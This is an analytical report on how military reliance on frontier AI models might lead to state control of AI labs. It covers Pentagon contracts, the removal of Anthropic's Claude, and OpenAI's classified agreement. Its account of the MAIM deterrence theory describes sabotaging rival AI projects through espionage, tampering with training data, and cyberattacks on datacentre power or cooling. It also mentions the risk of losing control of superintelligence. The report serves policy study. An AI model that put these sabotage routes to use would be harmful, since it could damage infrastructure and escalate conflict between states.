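# Military demand for frontier AI models and the path to state-run AGI projects

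## What is being claimed, and what must one know to judge it?

Private companies build the most capable AI systems. In the United States the leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which sell much the same technology to businesses, the public and the government. By 2026 the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies were using these companies' models, in some cases on classified networks, according to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a Cairo Review essay on how far each government might go in taking control of its AI industry. China has strong AI companies too, and its government has more ways to steer them.

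Two arguments start from this situation. According to the control argument, military reliance on AI companies will pull them into secret work, then into security vetting and government priorities, until the state directs what they develop. According to the distinguishability argument, once a country's military programme and its most advanced AI research have merged, a rival state can no longer tell whether it is seeing ordinary military modernisation or an attempt to build an overwhelmingly powerful AI, and may resort to sabotage or war. One can accept either argument and reject the other. A government could take over its AI companies and still admit foreign inspectors, and a rival could mistake a purely private project for a state one.

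### The models and the words for them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard describes companies swapping places on the leaderboards within weeks or even days. A model that an army buys as the best available can therefore be overtaken before the army finishes installing it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the idea measurable by defining AGI as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models across ten equally weighted cognitive domains, such as reasoning, memory and vision. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken, earned full marks for mathematics and none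 for storing new long-term memories. Congress did not define AGI in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the part of the annual US defence act that orders the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and assess whether adversaries are pursuing them.

Superintelligence is a much higher bar. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper central to both arguments, defines it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt once ran Google; and Alexandr Wang was chief executive of the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025. Here, a bid for superintelligence means a project intended to give one state sole possession of such a system and lasting dominance over its rivals.

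The US government has since made the word "superintelligence" harder to use. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new term keeps the old legal definition, which covers AI of any kind, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition. Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The name by itself is no evidence of a plan to build superintelligence, though a foreign analyst might understandably wonder whether there is one. This report always puts the official term in quotation marks.

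The route from today's models to superintelligence that worries strategists most is intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. In the strategy paper, Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times, which in theory equals the labour of a million researchers. Even a tenfold overall speedup, they argue, would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. They distinguish recursion from human researchers using AI as an assistant, which is already common. Recursion needs chips, electricity and a good starting model, none of which is specific to weapons work.

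### Secrecy

Classification is the legal system a government uses to restrict information whose disclosure would harm national security. A security clearance is the official permission that people, and company sites where secret work takes place, need to handle such information.

Classified deployment of an AI model differs from classified development in what is kept secret. In classified deployment, an agency runs a finished model on a secret government network. Analysts' questions and the model's answers may be secret, while the company goes on selling the same model to everyone else. In classified development, the law makes the training, methods or results secret. An AI company can do a lot of classified deployment without any classified development, and much of the control argument depends on whether that can continue.

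### Owning a company and controlling it

Hard nationalization means the state takes legal ownership of a company. Soft nationalization means the state gains control step by step, through contracts, rules, access rights and pressure, while ownership stays private. The Cairo Review's essay treats formal seizure as the extreme end of a continuum and focuses instead on who has custody of a model, who may use it, who may release it and who has final authority over it. These four powers are worth distinguishing because each can change hands without the others.

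Ownership means holding shares. The Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, but such a stake does not in itself let officials choose what engineers work on. Access is the right to use or examine a model. In June 2026 the president signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". According to the Cairo Review, the order created a voluntary 30-day channel through which companies can show agencies a model before launch, but did not introduce licensing. Release authority is the power to decide whether a model is released and to whom. It shifted for a time when the government restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, although Anthropic remained privately owned. Control of research is the power to decide what a company trains next and for what purpose, and a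 ministry could acquire it through funding alone.

*Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly distinguishes owning frontier AI from controlling it, and adds that the US government probably wants only certain kinds of control. The government could tightly control cyber operations, weapons work and efforts to keep technology from China while leaving commercial products largely alone.

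The term "nationalization" is also too broad if it includes regulation. Governments regulate airlines and drug makers closely, but few people would say they have nationalized them. In this report, a state-run AGI project is one in which a government sets the goals and controls staff access and release decisions, whoever owns the company. A testing requirement alone gives a government far less control than this.

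### The control argument, link by link

The argument first requires **military demand**. Armed forces must want frontier models in particular, and want them enough that losing a supplier would hurt. Neither is obvious. Defence buyers often prize reliability over the newest features, and jhallard points out that a model behind the frontier is fine for some military uses, while being ahead matters more in fields such as cyberwarfare. If several companies offer near-equivalents, or if a model that anyone can download is good enough, an army that falls out with one supplier can switch to another and has little need to control any of them.

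Military demand leads to **classified deployment** if the most valuable uses involve secret data. This condition is plausible for intelligence analysis or operational planning, but less so for payroll and maintenance schedules. Even where it holds, the model is finished before it is moved onto the classified network.

The next link in the chain is **cleared staff and secure sites**. Anyone who installs, adapts or repairs a model on a secret network needs a clearance. A small support team with clearances changes little about a company of several thousand people, so this link matters only if the requirements spread to the researchers who train the next model. A company that can keep its government unit separate may stop the chain here, and it would have good reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI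 companies, and they expect many other researchers to struggle to get a clearance too.

**Government priority and override** are two rights that are usually discussed together. Priority means that the state's orders are filled first when chips or engineers are short. The Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, already lets the president require this for defence orders. Override lets the state use a model in ways that the company's terms forbid. The Cairo Review's essay predicts that the state will demand assured access and override rights once frontier models become central to military operations. To secure these rights, rather than just demand them, the government needs either a law that covers the case or to be such a large customer that the company cannot afford to lose its business.

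The last step, **state direction of development**, is the largest. A government could win the right to use a model however it likes and still not control what the company trains next year. To direct development, it would have to set research goals, choose who may work on them and control release. Anyone who predicts this outcome needs to explain why guaranteed access would not satisfy the state, since access costs less and does not put officials in charge of a research organisation they may not know how to run.

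The whole chain is less likely than any one step in it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four transitions after military demand has a 70 percent chance of happening once the previous one has. The chance of reaching the end is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. The state could also take control for other reasons. The Cairo Review's essay lists military dependence as one of four triggers for deeper control. The others are a dangerous leap in a model's capabilities, a training run that regulators learn of too late, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A takeover after a catastrophic cyberattack would not confirm the control argument, because that argument is about what military demand causes.

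### Deterrence by sabotage

The distinguishability argument depends on a theory of why a rival would attack an AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues propose mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival project that threatens to give its owner AI dominance. They model it on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes first because the other would strike back. They argue that a state that builds superintelligence will either lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control, which leaves its rivals at its mercy. Rivals therefore have reason to act before the project succeeds. They can begin with espionage and move to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data, then to open cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or power supply, and in the extreme to missile strikes and wider hostilities.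 Burying or hardening a giant datacentre is slow and very expensive, so attacking one is easier than defending it, and a state that expects sabotage should decide not to seek AI dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers, and they use it to argue against a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence.

A state would launch a MAIM strike based on its judgement of what a rival is building, whereas nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that has already happened. MAIM therefore depends heavily on how good that judgement is. The argument that merging military and frontier AI makes the judgement worse has several steps.

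The merger has to hide something that a rival could otherwise see. Private AI companies launch products, publish some research and lose staff to one another, and classified development would cut off much of the information this gives rivals. But Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that several corporate projects already aim eventually at superintelligence. If Beijing already regards these as bids for dominance, a Pentagon contract adds little to its alarm. And if Beijing gets its information from spies inside the companies, new secrecy rules may hide less from it than one would expect.

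For deterrence to work, the rival must also take superintelligence seriously, because a government that sees AI as just a useful industrial technology has no reason to risk a war over a datacentre. The state building the system must believe that pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out.

The rival must also prefer acting on a suspicion to waiting. Let p be the probability it assigns to the project being a real bid, L its loss if a real bid succeeds, and C its loss from attempting sabotage, including from any retaliation. If sabotage would work, and waiting would let a real bid succeed, striking looks better whenever p × L is greater than C. When L is fifty times C, a suspicion of just over 2 percent is enough. Distinguishability, or how well an outsider can tell one purpose of a technology from another, matters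 because it allows p to fall close to zero for a harmless project. Poor distinguishability could also let a state hide a real bid inside a military programme without its rivals noticing.

The remaining step is from sabotage to war. Sabotage that degrades a training run might be mistaken for a software fault and lead to nothing. But a strike on a facility that also runs the target's command systems would be hard to overlook, and the target might see it as the start of a wider attack.

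### Arming with AI while deterring superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues support military use of AI. They call AI-enabled weapons and AI in command and control increasingly essential to military strength, and recommend secure supplies of drones, AI that helps officers sift battlefield data, and AI for offensive hacking, with humans approving the most serious decisions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises their advice as both deterring destabilising projects and integrating AI into the military. Hendrycks and colleagues also prefer light-touch legislation to nationalization, and warn that purging foreign researchers and moving the rest to an isolated site would raise the risk of escalation under MAIM.

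The two activities are hard to tell apart because both may draw on the same companies, chips and models. A company that supplies a hacking tool to a cyber command may also be training a more capable general model. Hendrycks and colleagues list next-generation drones and an AI cyberweapon able to wreck a country's critical infrastructure among the possible "superweapons" that could upset the balance of power. Yet they also recommend drones and hacking systems that differ from these in degree, a difference that is hard to judge from satellite photographs. They dismiss a voluntary pause in AI development partly because militaries want the hazardous capabilities that would trigger it.

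They recognise that states need to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones, and propose using the threat of sabotage to secure inspections. But their example of an acceptable facility is a datacentre that runs consumer services. A datacentre full of military models doesn't serve consumers, but it isn't a bid for superintelligence either, and a government would be especially reluctant to let a rival's inspectors into it. For such cases they suggest AI inspectors that could report only whether a site complies, without revealing classified material. They describe this idea as speculative but increasingly plausible.

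## How far do the armed forces depend on frontier models?

The control argument begins with military demand, which for frontier models is only a few years old. OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase but still forbade customers to develop weapons with its models. Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies in November 2024, and Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Anthropic kept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons but was the first to reach classified networks. It met the Pentagon's requirements for classified work in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and the defence software company Palantir hosted its model Claude on those networks.

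### Contracts and platforms

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is less than a tenth of one percent of the annual US defence budget of about a trillion dollars. The armed forces could depend heavily on a technology they spend little on, but the small sums suggest that the Pentagon was still trying it out in mid-2025.

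That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff chatbots for unclassified work, starting with Google's Gemini. A strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 then made AI a priority for the whole department. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, promised experiments with the leading American models across the department and rewards for units that rethink old methods around AI. The official summary, Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*, lists some of the seven projects meant to set the pace, including swarms of AI-powered machines, software agents for managing battles, faster conversion of intelligence into weapons, and GenAI.mil. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) explains that every military department and combatant command had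 30 days to name at least three more projects to follow them.

The largest expansion onto secret networks came on 1 May 2026, when the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their technology there "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which the Pentagon added later the same day. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the agreements cover Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's category for networks that handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official term for more sensitive ones. A Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still settling details, so the announcement doesn't prove that all eight had models running on these networks that day.

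Only three of the eight companies on the list train leading general-purpose models: OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI earlier in the year. The Pentagon therefore has few frontier developers to choose from. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter here mainly for the datacentres and cloud software they run to host models, and NVIDIA mainly for the chips it designs. Reflection is a start-up that NVIDIA backs. Anthropic was not on the list because it had refused the Pentagon's terms.

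### What the models do

Most of the known classified work involves turning large amounts of raw material into something an officer can read. Claude sorted satellite images and drone footage, helped analysts identify possible military targets, and supported research and intelligence gathering, according to BBC reporting summarised in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). Much of this happened inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Claude was also used for operational planning and handling classified documents, and Pentagon staff widely used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software, according to a March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026). The May agreements have similar purposes, which *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (Washington Technology,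 2026) lists as data synthesis, decision-making and battlefield awareness.

The models had a more direct role in combat during the war with Iran. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that in March AI was helping US forces quickly identify potential targets, and that the military was still using Claude in the war. But Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. The model ran on top of existing software and had no connection to "effectors", the systems that act on the physical world, so it could not issue a weapon command.

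Kahn's account is compatible with models having an important role in targeting. A model that selects which 50 of 5,000 images an analyst sees first will influence what gets bombed even if it doesn't control a weapon. But the account does mean that in early 2026 people could still do the model's job, more slowly, if it became unavailable. People will be less able to replace the battle management agents and swarms in the January strategy, which are supposed to work at speeds that leave little time for a person to step in.

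Pentagon staff use AI widely for office work, but not in much depth. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports what officials at a defence conference in September 2026 said about GenAI.mil. One had told a team not to bring in any product that it hadn't run through AI at least once, partly to force people to learn. Another, who paid privately for Claude, estimated that work taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home. This official complained that GenAI.mil had no way to build agents, no connection to email and no programming interface for other software to call the models. One person's estimate is weak evidence about productivity in general, but it is better evidence that the Pentagon can give its entire staff access to a frontier model without yet getting much of what the model can do.

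### Mythos at the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and carries out cyberattacks on foreign adversaries. Its use of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, is the clearest known case of an agency wanting one particular frontier model. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos because it feared hackers would exploit it. In April 2026 the news site Axios reported that the NSA was using the model, even though President Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products.

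In June the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to the NSA to help the agency use Claude Mythos. Accounts of that article differ on whether the model was used in attacks. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, presents Mythos as already part of the agency's attacks. Сизов (2026), in *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, writes more cautiously that the engineers were helping with certain applications and that it was unclear whether they or the model took part in hacking operations. The safer conclusion is that the NSA had the model and company staff to help with it.

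Mythos's value for defence is easier to establish. According to *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026), a US official said that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a red-team test, in which friendly testers play the attacker. Such a result gives an agency good reason to want the model before its adversaries have something similar.

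The order to drop Anthropic gave the Pentagon six months to wind down its use, which could explain why analysts kept using a tool they already had, but not why the NSA adopted a newly released one. The simplest explanation is jhallard's point about cyberwarfare, where a flaw that only one model finds can give access to a network, whereas a slightly better summary of a report rarely changes much.

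The White House, like Anthropic, could cut off the agency's access. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 24 June that some NSA units no longer had the model. The government probably would not have done this if it regarded the model as indispensable to the whole agency, though units working on the most important targets may have kept their access.

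### Measuring dependence

The armed forces depend on a frontier model to the extent that they would be worse off without it, which varies with what they could use instead. Heavy use is therefore not enough to show dependence. An office that sends thousands of queries a day to a chatbot may lose little if a similar one replaces it overnight, while a small team may rely on a single tool that has no equal.

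Suppose a military unit's work is worth 100 a month with the best model, 95 with the next-best model available and 60 with no frontier model. If the unit loses its best supplier, it loses 5 a month for as long as the gap between the two models lasts, plus the one-off cost of switching, which covers security approval, rebuilt software and retrained staff. If it loses every supplier, it loses 40 a month until it gets one back. Apart from the switching cost, a unit like this depends little on any one company but heavily on the companies as a group.

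For most of 2025, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be on the Pentagon's classified networks, which left the Pentagon with no known alternative there. Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs Pentagon research and engineering, says its leaders grasped this only in January 2026. After the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in it. Anthropic calls the question routine. Michael took it as a warning that the software might fail or refuse a request during the next operation. On a podcast quoted by Ma, he called the realisation "a whoa moment for the whole leadership at the Pentagon". Michael partly attributed Claude's position to Anthropic's practice of sending engineers to work alongside customers, which its competitors had done less.

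### Taking Claude out

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic allows a rough estimate of S. On 27 February 2026, after contract talks broke down, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier from certain government work. The Pentagon had about six months, until the end of August, to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic went to court, and in September an appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026).

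Replacements were available at once, at least on paper. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that xAI had won approval for classified use that same week. OpenAI announced a classified agreement within hours of the blacklisting. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to remove one model and install another. Some smaller contractors quickly dropped Claude. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites an investor at J2 Ventures who said ten of the firm's companies had stopped using it for defence work and were replacing it.

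The military's own systems took much longer, because people had built so much around the model. Maven contained many prompts and workflows that its developers had made with Claude Code, and one of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Pentagon developers stood to lose agents they had made to search large collections of data. Any new system also needed a security review before it could run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month to begin moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

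Many users did not want to switch from Claude. One IT contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said that some staff had gone back to searching data by hand with tools like Microsoft Excel. Others deliberately moved slowly, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. These people spoke anonymously and had an interest in keeping a tool they liked. But the return to Excel is some evidence about N for that kind of work, because it shows that people could carry on, though slowly, after they lost Claude and before they had a replacement.

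Kahn said that switching models causes problems that persist after the new software is running. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and experienced users learn where to check. After a switch, they may look for Claude's errors and miss the new model's. The staff who had built the most elaborate workflows would have to relearn the most.

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reports that in July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product by 1 September. On 10 September, after the original deadline had passed, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end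 of the month. In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The appeals court's ruling remained in place that autumn, and at the end of the year the Pentagon was working with Anthropic's competitors.

The removal therefore took a little over seven months from the order, about five weeks longer than planned. That is a long time for software that a technician can swap in minutes, but much less than the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had thought a single system might take. Fighting a war at the same time made the work harder for the Pentagon, but direct orders from the president probably made it faster than an ordinary change of supplier.

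Officials and users disagree about the last stage of the move away from Claude. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Several of the BBC's sources said the military kept using Claude until early October, including for operations against Iran. Both could be right if analysts still used Claude through other systems. A former defence official told the BBC that such tools are not "plug and play" and that removing them would be painful. That fits the missed deadline better than Michael's remark to reporters that the transition had "been great".

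The quality gap, A − B, may have been short-lived. In March, many people in the federal government considered Anthropic's models more capable than competing ones, according to Air Force Times. By September, Michael said, Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Michael had led the negotiations against Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge. His claim is still plausible because competitors released several new models in those months, and a contractor's complaint about Grok in March is weak evidence of how it performed in September.

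### One company or all of them

The Pentagon wanted to be able to change suppliers even before it fell out with Anthropic. The January memorandum required system designs that "must enable component replacement at commercial velocity", which Forecast International saw as a fairly ordinary continuation of older efforts to build military systems from interchangeable parts. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) predicts that the strategy will change how contractors design their systems and the terms they write on intellectual property and data. In a modular system, software such as Maven communicates with any model through a standard interface, so engineers can connect a new model without rewriting the whole system. This lowers S but can't eliminate it, because prompts that suit one model may fail with another, and security officials must still approve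 the new model.

Buying from several companies reduces the danger further. Michael wants every company on identical terms, for redundancy. He argues that a sole supplier might fall behind the frontier and leave soldiers with an inferior tool, a concern separate from Anthropic's ethics. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes that avoiding lock-in to a single vendor was also a stated aim of the May agreements. Small Wars Journal quotes a national security memorandum on AI that attributes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" to earlier administrations and directs agencies to use diverse suppliers, with the option of developing their own systems.

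These measures protect the Pentagon if it loses access to one AI company, but much less if it loses access to all of them. The strategy that makes models interchangeable also pushes units to reorganise their work around having a model, and each unit that does so lowers N. Staff who have never searched a database by hand can't fall back on Excel if the models become unavailable. By the end of 2026 the Pentagon probably depended less on any single AI company than a year earlier, but more on frontier AI as a whole.

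A switch between competitors can't show how the Pentagon would cope if they all withdrew or all insisted on the same limits. That was conceivable in early 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to any lawful use of their models, but on the day of the blacklisting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's "red lines". After protests from staff and the public, OpenAI added limits on surveillance to its Pentagon agreement. If Google and xAI had taken the same position, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, use weaker models or compel the companies by law.

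The armed forces also depend to some extent on companies that don't train frontier models. Palantir, for example, kept Maven while the model inside it changed. Its Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies are potentially worth more than $1 billion, at least five times the ceiling of Anthropic's contract. Replacing Palantir would mean replacing the software that connects the data, the model and the analyst, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows how long that would take.

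The two kinds of dependence have different implications for the control argument. The armed forces have little need to take over a difficult supplier if they can replace it in seven months, but depending on the industry as a whole gives them a reason to want guarantees from every company in it. The White House moved toward such guarantees in June 2026, when a presidential memorandum instructed agencies to ensure that no company or other entity could, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that US forces depend on. The instruction covers Anthropic's replacements just as it would have covered Anthropic.

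## What does classified work change inside an AI company?

The guarantees the White House sought from suppliers in June 2026 apply to AI systems that are already running. To get a system onto a secret network and keep it working there, a company must let the government inspect its premises and shareholder list and vet some of its staff. Defence contractors have followed such rules for decades. They are harder for an AI company to follow because the engineers who support a finished model may share an office with the people training the next one.

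### Getting onto a secret network

A company can avoid much of the burden by using a host that already has approval. Anthropic did so in 2024, when Palantir and Amazon Web Services provided the secure software and cloud services around Claude, according to Fortune (2026). A company that wants its own engineers on the network has to meet the requirements itself.

The model must run on computers and in rooms that security officials have inspected and accredited for a given level of secrecy. The most sensitive intelligence work takes place in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a guarded, soundproofed space where staff may not bring phones. Most SCIFs are offices or meeting rooms. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports a plan to run a whole AI cloud inside data centres accredited to this standard. The scale matters because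 chips that can run a frontier model for thousands of analysts can also retrain one.

The company also needs a facility clearance, the government's finding that it is fit to hold classified information. An agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company by showing that a contract requires access to such information. The company's senior manager, its security officer and the person in charge of preventing insider threats then need personal clearances at the same level.

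Before granting a facility clearance, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency checks the company for foreign ownership, control or influence. The company must disclose foreign shareholders with 5 percent or more, foreign directors, and large foreign debts or revenues. A foreign minority investor seldom blocks a clearance, and a board resolution denying the investor access to classified information is often enough. If foreigners control the company, stricter remedies apply, such as a proxy agreement, under which cleared American citizens vote the shares and the foreign owners keep little more than the profits. These rules matter to AI companies because Gulf state funds help pay for their expensive training runs. MGX of Abu Dhabi, for example, has invested in OpenAI.

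Employees who handle secrets need personal security clearances. Investigators examine their finances, criminal records, drug use and foreign ties. Once cleared, employees must report foreign travel and close personal relationships with foreigners. The company must report suspicious approaches, changes in its ownership, any loss of secrets, and damaging information about its cleared employees. Defence contracts also commonly require it to report a cyberattack on sensitive but unclassified military data within 72 hours.

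These rules apply to the part of the company that does the classified work. If a subsidiary holds the clearance, the parent company can formally exclude itself from classified information and run its other business as before. An AI company can therefore legally confine secrecy to a small cleared unit, but whether it can do so in practice depends on what the unit has promised to do.

### OpenAI's agreement

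OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published on 28 February 2026 and expanded on 2 March, sets out the main terms of one such promise. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, never on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer, where they might steer a weapon with no outside connection. The company runs its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers, smaller programs that check how people are using the model, and it doesn't supply models without safety training. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and safety researchers with clearances stay "in the loop".

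The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI names three exceptions, which it calls red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The published clause on weapons is narrower than the red line. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Officials could relax that policy, but OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. OpenAI also says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

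The agreement also leaves out the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies, which under the March addition need a new agreement before they can use OpenAI's services. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, said the contract does not cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs covert action and much intelligence gathering, according to Fortune (2026). She also said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place, according to The Intercept (2026), so these limits may change.

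Running a model in the cloud keeps its weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine what it does, off the military's own devices. But a company can't check how analysts use the model on a secret network unless some of its staff are allowed to see what the analysts typed. By keeping control of the safety layer, OpenAI committed itself to getting security clearances for safety and alignment researchers, who at AI companies often work on training as well. A supplier that hands over a model and doesn't monitor its use needs fewer clearances but knows less about what the military does with it. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

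OpenAI says it can verify its red lines independently because it runs and updates the classifiers. This seems to conflict with the June memorandum, which bars suppliers from modifying or degrading military systems without approval. Adding a classifier that blocks a category of request modifies the system, and an officer whose request is blocked would probably say it degrades the system too. If agencies apply the memorandum literally, OpenAI can still detect a breach but may need approval to stop it.

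The Intercept sued for the contract papers and obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages. A version dated 27 February allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region. The government completely blacked out that version's "System Oversight" section. The papers for Google and xAI contain no section with that title, but the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks. OpenAI's description of its safeguards may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check it against the redacted section.

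### From deployment to development

Secrecy extends beyond deployment to development when the company builds something secret into a model or learns something secret about it.

Classified work would change a company's model most directly if the model were trained on classified data. A model on a secret network could already read a secret document that an analyst gave it, but this didn't change its weights. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan in which a copy of a company's model would be trained in an accredited data centre on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it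 only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials wanted to try unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images. As of December 2026, no news outlet had reported that training on secret data had begun.

Under this plan, a company's model could enter a classified environment, but the version trained there couldn't leave. A trained model may reproduce pieces of what it learned, so officials would have to treat the new weights as at least as secret as the data. Even inside the government, a model trained on one agency's reports could reveal them to a user who has a clearance but no permission to see them. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes the attraction as more accurate and detailed answers about situations that never became public.

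The company's main model and its general training recipe would stay unclassified. But each time the company released a better model, the Pentagon would have to repeat the classified training on a copy of it or keep using an older one. If repeating the training became a burden, officials might ask to add classified data earlier, during the main training run. The company would have a strong commercial reason to refuse, because it could not sell the resulting model to the public.

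The US government already keeps some results of its AI tests secret. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, began testing whether Claude would reveal weapons knowledge. Anthropic couldn't have graded such a test alone because the correct answers are secret. The tests of hacking ability under the June 2026 executive order are classified too, and developers receive the results only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that this wording may leave developers with little insight into how officials judged their models.

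A secret test changes development when the company has to act on the result. Suppose a cleared employee learns from a classified test that a model has a flaw, and fixing it requires new training data that uncleared colleagues will prepare. The employee can ask for the data but may not be able to explain why, and the colleagues can't check whether the fix worked. A company can manage this for a few narrow dangers such as nuclear weapons. If the most important facts about every new model were secret, the company would need clearances for the people who decide how to train its models.

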